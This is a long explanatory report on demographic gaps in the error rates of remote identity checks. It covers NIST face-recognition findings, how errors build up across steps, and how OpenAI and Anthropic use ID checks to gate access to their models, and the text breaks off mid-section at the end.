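# Demographic error gaps in identity checks for access to AI models

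## How does a remote identity check work, and how are its errors counted?

A remote identity check is an online process that confirms who someone is from a photographed identity document and, usually, a selfie. People go through one to open a bank account, apply for a loan or use a government service, and some AI companies now require one before giving users access to certain models or features. This requirement is an access gate. The check can err by passing an impostor or by turning away the document's rightful owner. A demographic gap is a difference in the rate of either error between groups defined by age, sex, race, skin tone, origin or disability.

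No AI company appears to have published its identity check's rejection rates by demographic group. Evidence about such gaps comes from government tests, vendors' tests and the records of other services that use the same kind of software.

### One applicant, step by step

Suppose that Ana, a biologist, wants to use an AI model that requires an identity check. The company sends her to a web page where she photographs her driving licence and takes a selfie. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this remote unattended identity proofing, and its *Identity Proofing Overview* defines it as a fully automated process on devices and in places that the provider does not control. Ana's phone, the lighting in her kitchen and the steadiness of her hand therefore all affect the result.

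The software first needs a usable picture of the licence. Glare or blur can stop Ana here, before her identity is assessed. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, part of the guidelines that US federal agencies follow, gives an applicant's inability to capture a clear image as an ordinary example of failure.

The next step is document validation, in which software checks whether the licence is genuine, readable and of an accepted type. The software examines the layout and security features, looks for signs of tampering, and compares the barcode data with the printed text. Some providers also look up the name and date of birth in official records, where a recent name change can cause a mismatch. Genuine documents often fail this step. The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven validation systems on Maryland and California IDs in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. The best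 system wrongly rejected 0.6% of genuine documents and the worst more than 97%, according to Biometric Update's trade-press report *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

The software must then find Ana's portrait on the licence and crop it out. Some of the 16 systems in the rally's face-matching track failed at this step, and for a couple of vendors the failures differed between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

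Those 16 systems had little trouble taking the selfie, but the test conditions were favourable. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the volunteers used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 or a Samsung Galaxy S22. An applicant at home with a cheap or old phone may do worse.

A liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photo, a mask or a video on a screen. It can wrongly classify Ana as an attack. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* summarised the rally's results for this step in March 2026. They were better than those for document validation but far worse than those for face matching.

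An algorithm then compares Ana's selfie with her licence photo. If the two match, the provider has confirmed who she is, and the company applies its own eligibility rules, such as a minimum age or a list of permitted countries. NIST treats eligibility as a separate decision outside its guidelines. A refusal on that ground is not an error of the identity check, even if the rule affects one group more than another. Fraud checks can also interrupt the process at any point. NIST tells providers to look for warning signs such as blocklisted proxies and internet addresses, so an honest applicant on a flagged network can fail even if her licence is genuine and her face matches it.

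### Scores and the threshold

Researchers have measured the face match more than any other step. The software finds the face in each photo, aligns it and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It then compares the two templates and returns a similarity score. According to NIST, an algorithm declares a match when the score equals or exceeds a threshold. The system's owner chooses that threshold to carry out a policy, as Grother of NIST explained in the lecture *Face Recognition* (2026).

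Face recognition algorithms do not score similarity on a common scale. Grother ran two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through four algorithms. A 2025 algorithm gave the pair a score of 0.41, which was a strong match. A 2014 algorithm from another company gave it 0.56, which was a failed match because about two in every thousand pairs of strangers would have scored that high. A threshold can therefore be interpreted only through the two error rates it produces. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the algorithm wrongly matches, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it fails to match.

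An invented example shows how the error rates change. Ten pairs of photos of strangers score 8, 14, 19, 23, 30, 35, 41, 46, 54 and 61. Ten pairs that each show one person twice score 48, 57, 63, 68, 74, 79, 83, 88, 91 and 95. The people in those same-person pairs are group A. A second group, B, has same-person scores that are all ten points lower, perhaps because poor lighting hides detail in their selfies.

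| Threshold | Strangers wrongly matched | Group A wrongly not matched | Group B wrongly not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 60 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 70 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 removes every false match and quadruples the false non-matches in group A. Group B does worse at every threshold, although the software applies the same rule to everyone. The gap between the groups also depends on the threshold, which the owner chooses based on how much they fear impostors, not on anything about either group.

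NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and a false non-match rate of 1 in 100 or better, at one fixed threshold for all groups. Owners do not always know where to set that threshold. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that most systems in an earlier Homeland Security test had difficulty with thresholds meant to hit a target false match rate. A buyer learns very little from a low false non-match rate advertised without the false match rate, since a vendor can lower the false non-match rate by loosening the threshold.

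### How the errors of the steps add up

Ana gets through only if she passes every step, so small error rates accumulate. Suppose a check has five steps and each wrongly rejects 2% of genuine applicants, independently of the others. The share who pass all five is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so 9.6% fail. Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the total could be anywhere from 2%, if the same people fail every step (for instance because their cameras are bad), to 10%, if no two steps would reject the same person.

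Gaps between groups accumulate in the same way. If each step rejects 3% of a second group's genuine applicants instead of 2%, the whole check rejects 14.1% of them. The gap grows from one percentage point per step to about four and a half overall.

The effect of a demographic gap also depends on which step it occurs in. ID R&D, a vendor, gives a worked example with 10,000 genuine face samples. The liveness check rejects 420 of them, or 4.2%. Of the 9,580 that go on to the face match, 5 fail, a false non-match rate of 0.052%. Together the two steps reject 425, or 4.25%. If a group had twice the matching errors, about 5 more people in 10,000 would be rejected. If instead the liveness check's error rate were a quarter higher for that group, 105 more would be rejected. These numbers are illustrative and other systems will differ, but they show why a very good face-matching score tells us little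 about who passes the whole check.

### Difference and ratio

If a check wrongly rejects a share *a* of one group and a larger share *b* of another, the gap can be stated as a difference, *b* − *a*, in percentage points, or as a ratio, *b* / *a*. A system with a smaller difference than another can still have a larger ratio.

| | First group | Second group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
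| System X | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2.0 |
| System Y | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 |

System X is less fair than system Y when judged by the ratio of the two groups' error rates. But with 100,000 genuine applicants in each group, X turns away 1,000 more people from the second group than from the first, and Y turns away 5,000 more. The difference in error rates is therefore a better guide to how many people lose access. The ratio is more useful for finding out whether an algorithm handles one group's faces worse, because it can show a gap even when errors are rare. However, when the best group's error rate is close to zero, the ratio can be enormous even though the system refuses hardly anyone. Comparing pass rates instead makes the gap look small, since system X passes 99% of one group and 98% of the other, which a vendor could truthfully call nearly equal.

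Testers have not settled on one measure of demographic gaps. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a set of public tables on face algorithms, ranks the algorithms by the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's, among other measures. For identity services, NIST requires that no group's error rate be more than 25% above the whole population's. If the overall false non-match rate is 0.6%, no group's may exceed 0.75%, a difference of 15 people in 10,000.

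Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, used the difference between each group's error rate and the system's average. They called a system inequitable if any group's rate fell outside a band around that average, and they set the band's width to allow for chance variation in the sample. For one system, the average was 10.5% and the band ran from 6% to 15%. A group with a 14.9% error rate would have counted as equitable, although that rate is 42% higher than the average. Such a result does not show that there is no gap, only that the sample could not distinguish the gap from chance.

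### What the sources call these errors

The error rate that matters for genuine applicants is the false rejection rate, the share of them whom the whole check, or a named step of it, turns away. Few sources use exactly that term, and the differences matter because several of the official rates leave out people who failed at an earlier step. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, separates failures to acquire, where the system never obtains features it can compare, from comparison errors. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) similarly uses one rate for genuine people whom the liveness check classifies as attackers and another for those who get no response.

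| Name in the sources | What it counts | Plain equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate (FNR), in Fatima and colleagues | Genuine people whom any component rejects | False rejection rate of the whole check |
| False reject rate (FRR), in ISO/IEC | Genuine attempts to prove identity by face or another biometric that the system rejects | False rejection rate of the biometric steps together |
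| Document false rejection rate (DFRR), in NIST | Genuine documents judged invalid, out of those the system processed | False rejection rate of document validation |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), in ISO/IEC | Genuine presentations that the liveness check classes as attacks | False rejection rate of the liveness check |
| False non-match rate (FNMR), in Grother | Same-person comparisons that score below the threshold | False non-match rate |

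The labels are not always reliable. Biometric Update's article on document validation, for one, writes plain FRR for errors that NIST would call DFRR.

Suppose 10,000 genuine people apply, the software cannot extract the ID photo for 500 of them, and 95 of the other 9,500 fail the face match. The false non-match rate is 1%, which meets NIST's limit, but the check has turned away 595 people, almost 6% of applicants. If the 500 come mostly from one group, perhaps holders of an older licence design, a table of false non-match rates by group will not show the disparity, because those people never reached the face match.

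### Three kinds of test

ISO/IEC sorts evaluations into three types, and each can miss a gap that another would reveal. One type, the technology evaluation, is an algorithm test that runs software on stored photographs. NIST's tables come from tests of this kind. For false non-matches, NIST compares medium-quality photos from airport immigration desks with high-quality portraits, at a threshold that gives one false match in 100,000. Every algorithm is tested on the same images, and the test can be large enough to detect very rare errors. But because the photos have already been taken, an algorithm test does not include failures that occur when someone struggles with a phone or holds a licence that the software does not recognise. NIST's test also uses airport photos rather than selfies.

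In a scenario test, recruited people use a working system from start to finish, or one step of it. The face-matching track of the Homeland Security rally had 1,632 volunteers at a Maryland facility, according to Mobile ID World. The organisers supplied the phones and examined the steps of the check separately. Fatima and colleagues had 3,991 people take the whole check on their own mobile devices, so their test included the bad light and old cameras that a facility removes. In both designs the organisers have good reason to believe that the participants are genuine, so they can count a rejection as an error. The weakness is that people who volunteer and finish may be more at ease with the technology than those who don't.

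The remaining type is the operational evaluation, which uses records from a system in use. ISO/IEC (2012) covers it in a separate standard for live and pilot deployments. The pass rates that AI companies hold would be records of this type, and only they could show directly how the checks treat people who want access to a model. They are also the hardest to interpret, because a log records who was rejected but not who was genuine. If 10 of 100 attempts fail, and the only fraudulent attempts are 4 of those 10, the false rejection rate is 6 out of 96, or 6.25%, rather than 10%. An operator cannot calculate this rate without knowing which rejected attempts were fraudulent. Comparing groups also requires a record of applicants' age, sex or race.

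## Which AI services require an identity check, and what happens to those who fail?

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask some of their users for a government ID and often a live selfie. OpenAI checks developers who want access to certain models, security researchers who want fewer refusals, and adults whom its software has mistaken for teenagers. Anthropic checks some users of its assistant, Claude. Persona, an identity-verification company, runs Anthropic's check and several of OpenAI's, so someone whose face or passport Persona's software handles badly could fail at both companies.

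### Developers who want OpenAI's gated models

Programmers connect their own software to OpenAI's models through an interface called the API. Each customer's account there counts as an "organisation", even if it has only one member. In April 2025, to reduce misuse, OpenAI began requiring a government ID before an organisation could use its most advanced models. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

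Under the October 2026 version of OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may now require a check before someone uses certain products, features, models or programmes. It may verify the business, the person or both, though advertisers need only business verification. An individual can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access. A freelancer who has used her passport to verify one client's organisation therefore can't do the same for another client.

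Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee access. Approval for one product does not automatically carry over to another, and some features require a separate review. OpenAI does not list there which models require the check, so it is hard to say exactly which ones a rejected developer cannot use.

OpenAI's list of common reasons for failure includes expired or cropped documents, details that do not match the account, technical faults, and a portrait that does not match the selfie. Some of these are applicants' mistakes, but the last could also be a false non-match, in which the software wrongly decides that the two images show different people. OpenAI says it gives no additional details about specific decisions, so it would not tell an applicant that this had happened. It also says nobody can manually override a result. Applicants can retry or appeal only where the notice or the product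 offers that option.

A developer who fails OpenAI's identity check keeps their existing access, but that access becomes less useful over time because OpenAI retires old models and can require the check for new ones.

OpenAI also occasionally asks users for more information, such as a copy of a government ID, to make sure that they are eligible to use its services, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* It allows no exceptions, but invites people who have trouble with the check to get in touch. Because the check determines whether someone may use the services at all, a person who fails could presumably lose their whole account.

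### Security researchers who want fewer refusals

OpenAI's models refuse many requests that could help an attacker break into a computer system, though people who defend those systems often need to ask for the same things. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. The standard version of GPT-5.5 flagged the request or offered a harmless substitute, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. The same model wrote the demonstration for a vetted user. OpenAI said it wanted to put stronger cyber capabilities "in the right hands".

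In August 2026 OpenAI divided this programme, which it now calls Daybreak, into two tiers named Blue and Red, as The Stack reported. By the end of November, OpenAI offered Blue users reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. Only Red users get reduced refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Red users can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, and Red organisations can seek separate approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

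OpenAI vets organisations to decide who gets Red, its most permissive access, and individuals cannot apply. A researcher who works alone therefore gets fewer refusals only on older models if she passes every check, and misses out on that if she is wrongly rejected.

Before the identity check, an individual who wants Blue must have a paid plan, a physical security key, and a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security. Existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. The applicant must also be at least 18 and live in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak. OpenAI then weighs the intended use, the risk, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Many applicants may therefore be refused for reasons unrelated to their face or documents.

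A rejected applicant may not be able to tell whether they failed the identity check or were found ineligible. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held access since April reported switching to a new personal account and passing Persona's check. OpenAI then told the user that their identity could not be verified or that the account was ineligible. If OpenAI uses the same message in both cases, even a large collection of users' complaints could not show how often the identity check itself fails.

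Another user, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, lost Blue after holding it for more than a month because of a fault on OpenAI's side. The user reapplied as instructed and received the same message. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier result or change the new one. In its Daybreak guidance, OpenAI acknowledges a fault of this kind, apologises for it, and tells affected users to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval.

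These are two people's accounts, and neither person mentions their age, race or any other characteristic. The accounts show that someone may have to pass an identity check more than once. OpenAI also requires a new check from people who lost access to Daybreak because of their security settings. Each repeat check adds to the risk that the software rejects a genuine person.

### Adults whom ChatGPT takes for teenagers

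ChatGPT instead gives everyone access first, then uses software to select which users to question. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) compared it to YouTube's system. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system considers signals such as the general topics a person discusses, when they use ChatGPT and how old the account is. Its prediction can override the date of birth the user gave.

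The system moves accounts it classifies as belonging to minors into ChatGPT for Teens, which limits material such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system moves adults there too. To get out, they go through Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. In Italy it may ask for both.

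The two methods can fail in different ways. With an ID, Persona reads the date of birth and checks that the selfie matches the portrait, so the face match can fail as in any remote identity check. With a selfie alone, there is no portrait to match, and the software has to estimate the person's age from their face. An adult who looks young could fail even if the software would recognise her in another photo. False non-match rates therefore don't measure errors in the selfie-only method. Someone who cannot take a selfie can use an ID instead.

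A demographic gap could also begin before Persona is involved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prediction wrongly places 2% of one group's adults in teen mode and 4% of another's. If all of them try to correct the mistake and Persona wrongly rejects 10% from each group, 200 of every 100,000 adults in the first group would stay in teen mode, compared with 400 in the second. Persona's rejection rates would be equal, so OpenAI would have to publish the errors of both stages for anyone to find the gap.

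OpenAI has narrowed its promise to wrongly classified users. Its original announcement said they would "always" have a fast and simple way to restore their full access. By mid-November 2026, the company still promised this to adults whom an updated prediction had moved out of the ordinary version. Other users had to check their settings to see whether they could verify, and OpenAI warned that the option sometimes appeared on phones for accounts that could not use it.

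People who stay in teen mode can generally keep using ChatGPT. But in some places the law requires an age check before people can continue using it, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* An adult who fails the check in one of those places could lose access entirely.

### Users whom Anthropic asks for ID

Anthropic introduced identity checks through Persona in April 2026. It says in *Identity verification on Claude* that the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use "certain capabilities", during routine platform integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. It does not name the capabilities.

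In June, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman described the ID request more narrowly. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), he said it applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and let them appeal instead of losing the account outright. At the end of August, Anthropic's help page still listed the wider set of triggers. An appeal route for flagged accounts would reach far fewer users than routine checks, so the difference matters a good deal when estimating how many people a demographic gap could affect. Anthropic has published no count of the users it asks for ID.

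The June explanation accompanied a new privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy, as archived by ConductAtlas, allows Anthropic to ask users to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances" and describes the data it collects from those who choose to comply. SC Media lists a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the face's geometry. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, these changes apply only to consumer accounts on the Free, Pro and Max plans.

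The revised policy does not apply to business customers, as Techzine reported, but organisations still face checks. Anthropic's August help page describes business verification, in which the person acting for the organisation must supply its registration details and have a photo ID and a phone ready for a possible selfie. A failed face match could therefore hold up a whole company's application.

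Persona collects and holds the ID and the selfie. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, and Anthropic staff can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. In ChatGPT's age check, OpenAI never receives the images and Persona deletes them within seven days. OpenAI's arrangement exposes less personal data, but no OpenAI employee can compare the two photos and see that the software was wrong.

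Age checks for Claude go through a different company, Yoti, according to SQ Magazine. In *Help with age verification*, a thread on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, Seamus (2026) found the Yoti app itself accessible but had trouble positioning their face for the camera. The check was apparently for a Claude account. One forum post is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it is an example of a disability-related obstacle to using an AI service.

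A user who fails Anthropic's identity check gets several attempts. Anthropic advises people to retake the photo in better light, remove anything that obstructs the face, or use another ID. It says these steps resolve most failures but gives no figure. After the last attempt, the user can fill in a help form, and Anthropic promises to "take a look". Anthropic at first let people take the selfie with a computer's webcam, but the August version of its equipment rule calls for a phone with a camera.

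Some users pass the check and then lose their account. Anthropic treats the ban as a separate decision, which users can appeal to its Safeguards team through a separate form. The earlier version of the help page listed being under 18 and using the service from an unsupported location as possible reasons. Users banned this way may feel that they failed the identity check.

### What a rejected person can do next

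The table compares the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic had published for each gate between August and November 2026.

| Gate | Another attempt | Appeal or human review | Explanation | Access that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, organisation verification | Only if the notice or product offers one | Appeal only if offered; no manual override | General list of causes, no details of the decision | Everything the user already had |
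| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue for individuals | Only if the flow offers one | Support staff cannot override the result | No details of the checks behind the result | ChatGPT with standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, age check in ChatGPT | Adults moved into teen mode can verify at any time; no limit on attempts stated | No review of a failed check described | General guidance on acceptable IDs and selfies | ChatGPT with teen protections, unless the law requires the check |
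| Anthropic, identity check | Several within the flow | Help form after the last attempt; staff can see the records | General list of causes | Not stated; a ban has its own appeal |

Anthropic's procedure gives a genuine person more chances to correct an error. A second photo can fix glare or a badly placed face, but it may do little for someone whose licence design the software does not recognise. That person would need a human reviewer or a different document. OpenAI's individual Daybreak applicants have no human reviewer to turn to once they run out of attempts.

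OpenAI has not given its reasons for the strict rule. The most plausible defence is that an impostor who cannot fool the software may be able to talk a support agent into approving the account, and that a detailed explanation would help him prepare a better forgery. This argument is stronger for Daybreak, which removes some protections against cyberattack, than for a check that guards ordinary features. It is also a better reason to withhold fraud signals than to avoid telling someone that their photo was too dark.

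### Employees and people who work alone

Two equally skilled researchers can face different checks at OpenAI, and one with an employer may never have to show a passport. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the employer submits a form, then Persona emails the employer's contact and runs a "Know Your Business" check on the organisation. OpenAI then judges eligibility and suitability itself. Once it approves the organisation, an administrator there turns on Daybreak for chosen employees.

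The steps do not include an ID check for each of those employees. A researcher who applies alone must pass one, which exposes her to errors in document validation, liveness checks and face matching. An organisation that disagrees with the result can also ask its OpenAI account team to confirm its eligibility, but an individual deals with a support desk that cannot change the decision.

Many people can therefore avoid any demographic gap in the software by applying through an employer, but freelancers and students remain exposed to it. The inequality in final access would depend partly on who can apply through an employer, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the make-up of its individual applicants.

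### Did the US export controls lead to nationality checks?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The restriction lasted about two and a half weeks.

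Rumours followed that Fable 5 had returned with compulsory ID and nationality checks. The website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) published such a report but withdrew it on 22 June because it could not substantiate the claim. PPC Land dates the privacy policy's publication to 8 June, four days before the order arrived, so the policy was not a response to the order.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it had agreed to give the government earlier access for testing, share information about misuse, devote staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. Its list of commitments includes no identity or nationality condition for ordinary users. The Commerce Secretary's letter mentioned the company's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Financial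 Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

The US government restricted access to some models by organisation. It let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

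A similar order could still lead to nationality checks. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would require more than today's checks because most driving licences do not state nationality. Many people would need a passport, and those without one would fail however well the software worked.

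Some users suspect that nationality affects whether they keep their accounts after an identity check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported in October that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, had lost their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause.

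## Do face algorithms make more errors for some groups?

Most face-matching algorithms make more errors for some groups than for others, but the size of the gap depends on the kind of error. False matches, in which the software mistakes two people for the same person, can be a hundred times as common in one group as in another. False non-matches, in which it fails to recognise that two photos show the same person, usually differ between groups by a factor of less than three. A false non-match is the greater risk for someone applying for access to an AI model, because the software fails to match her selfie to the photo on her licence.

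These measurements come from visa offices, border desks, police files and research collections, so applying them to access gates requires some inference.

### What NIST found in 2019

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four US government collections of police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos, and border photos of arriving travellers. The first three collections mostly meet photographic standards, but the border photos do not because officers have little time and poor conditions. Only the mugshot files recorded race, so for the other collections the NIST team used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

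False match rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. On the application portraits, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China instead had low rates on East Asian faces. In the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians also had high rates. Women had more false matches than men across algorithms and collections, but this gap was smaller than the gap between races. Children and old people had more false matches than middle-aged people.

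The groups with the most false non-matches depended on the type of photo. On mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the highest rates, while white and African American people had the lowest. On the border pictures, rates were generally higher for people from Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality, since police photographers use a set-up designed to produce good pictures of people of every race. A selfie taken at home is probably more like the border pictures than the mugshots.

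People often confuse these findings with those of earlier studies in which software guessed a person's sex from a photo and did badly on Black women. Those studies do not measure how often a face match fails, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching two photos and the software for it works differently.

The 2019 results are also out of date because algorithms have improved a great deal. In a 2026 lecture, Grother showed large and lasting gains by one developer, Rank One Computing, between 2017 and 2026. The remaining errors come mostly from very poor images, long gaps between photos, children's faces and injuries. NIST also notes that it tests prototypes that developers submit, not the finished products that customers buy.

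### One threshold for every group

NIST publishes running tables on demographic gaps, last updated in March 2025. In each table, it applies a single threshold per algorithm to everybody. The false match table uses a threshold that produces an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. The false non-match table uses a stricter threshold, with a false match rate of 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. Because the thresholds differ, a buyer cannot combine a figure from each table to describe one working system.

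A single threshold gives groups different error rates if their scores differ. In the invented example in the first section, ten pairs of strangers scored between 8 and 61, and ten same-person pairs from group A scored between 48 and 95. At a threshold of 62, the software matches none of the strangers and rejects two of group A's genuine pairs. If every pair of strangers in a group C scores ten points higher, perhaps because the software is worse at telling its members' faces apart, two of that group's ten pairs of strangers match. The owner can prevent this by raising the threshold to 72, but the software then rejects four of group A's genuine pairs instead of two. Reducing false matches in one group can therefore increase false rejections in another.

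Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies hide this effect. Researchers often set a separate threshold for each group to equalize false match rates, then compare false non-match rates. Almost all real systems use one fixed threshold for everyone.

NIST's false match table divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It compares each person only with strangers of the same sex, age band and region, because people who look very different rarely match by mistake. Grother showed that a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics matched Polish men with Nigerian men, all aged 20 to 35, in at most about one in a million comparisons. An impostor with a stolen licence would naturally choose one whose owner resembles him, so the same-group comparison is also the more realistic test.

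The same Innovatrics algorithm, at a nominal false match rate of 0.00003, produced very different rates for different groups:

| People compared with strangers from their own group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | About 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | About 1 in 72 |

The rate for the older Nigerian women is more than 200 times the rate for the young Polish men and more than 400 times the nominal rate. Grother also charted a 2020 algorithm from the Chinese company CloudWalk to check whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased. At the same nominal rate, the highest rate on that chart was still about 1 in 150.

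These are two algorithms out of hundreds, and both are several years old, which is a long time in this field. Results for one algorithm are weak evidence about another, which is why NIST tells owners to "know your algorithm". An applicant cannot follow this advice because she does not know the name and version of the software that compares her photos, or the threshold it uses.

NIST's summary of false non-matches is less detailed. It gives the best and worst rates for any region of birth, the ratio between them, and several other measures of spread, but has no columns for age or sex. An algorithm that failed old people twice as often as young people in every region could therefore show no gap in the table.

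The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that face algorithms in NIST's evaluations make an error about once in 1,000 attempts when people cooperate in controlled settings, depending on conditions. If the best-served group failed at that rate and another group failed three times as often, the software would reject 20 more people per 10,000 in the second group than in the first. That gap is small compared with the errors of the document and liveness steps, but it will be larger when the photos are worse.

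### Why the two errors have different causes

A false non-match happens when two pictures of the same person look too different. The face may have changed, or the camera may have recorded it badly. NIST says photography alone can create a demographic gap by underexposing dark skin, overexposing fair skin, or placing the camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people. A face-matching algorithm may therefore compare clear pictures of everyone equally well and still fail one group more often.

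Error rates differ by age, and better lighting cannot fix this. Grother reported a test in which Clearview AI software searched for travellers in a collection of 1.6 million photos. Among people first photographed in their early teens, the search missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men ten years later. Recognition worked best for people between 30 and 60. These miss rates would be lower in an identity check, because comparing two photos is easier than searching a large collection. Some other algorithms also did much better. Still, the pattern suggests that a 24-year-old with an old ID portrait is more likely to be wrongly rejected than a 45-year-old whose portrait is equally old.

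False matches occur even when every photo is excellent, because two people's faces can resemble each other in the features the algorithm extracts. If an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group, more of those scores cross the threshold. NIST suggests this may happen because developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from that group.

The remedy depends on the cause of the error. Grother and colleagues point out that a better camera or a second attempt can correct a false non-match. A second attempt does not reduce a gap in false matches, because the scores come from how the algorithm represents the faces. A second selfie also won't help a genuine applicant who was rejected because the portrait on the ID is old or blurred.

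### What shifts a group's scores

Developers train a face-matching algorithm on pairs of photos, adjusting it to give a higher score when a pair shows one person and a lower score when it shows two. If few of the photos show South Asian women, for instance, the algorithm gets little training in telling them apart. NIST's 2019 results fit this explanation. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no dramatic difference in false matches between Asian and white faces, whereas American algorithms had high false match rates for Asian faces. Grother called this an encouraging sign for more diverse training data, but the study did not test what caused the gap.

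Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) tested the explanation in *Frequency Matters* by leaving groups out of the training data. They trained one model on about 1.2 million photos, divided evenly between African, Asian, Indian and white faces, and four more models that each left out one group. They then looked at which parts of the image information each model used.

Software can split any picture into frequency bands. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, such as the outline of a jaw, and high frequencies carry fine texture. Huber and colleagues removed one band at a time from both photos in a pair and recorded how much the similarity score changed. The bands that mattered most differed by ethnicity, and the differences were larger in more biased models. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that removing a band also produces pictures unlike any in the training set, so some of the change in score may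 come from their unfamiliarity. The experiment shows that a model processes faces differently across groups in ways that people cannot see, but it does not show vendors how to fix the problem.

Too little training data for some groups cannot be the whole cause. In their review of earlier work, Huber and colleagues cite a study in which balancing men and women in the training set did not necessarily narrow the error gap between them. Other studies point to hairstyles that cover part of the face, facial hair, make-up, and the brightness of the face in the picture. These factors depend on the person's appearance that day or on the photo, so no choice of training data would remove them all.

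Even where balanced training data would help, it is hard to achieve. Developers collect millions of pictures, often from the internet, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that commercial companies generally do not give details of their training sets. It is also unclear which groups to balance. Adding African American faces may not reduce errors for East Africans, and researchers do not know whether skin tone or face shape accounts for more of the gap. The federation expects developers to reduce the gaps in the near term but not to eliminate them.

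### Are newer algorithms fairer?

As face algorithms become more accurate, the absolute difference in error rates between groups tends to shrink, but the ratio may not. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested one commercial system and seven open ones and found that the newer systems were more accurate but not fairer.

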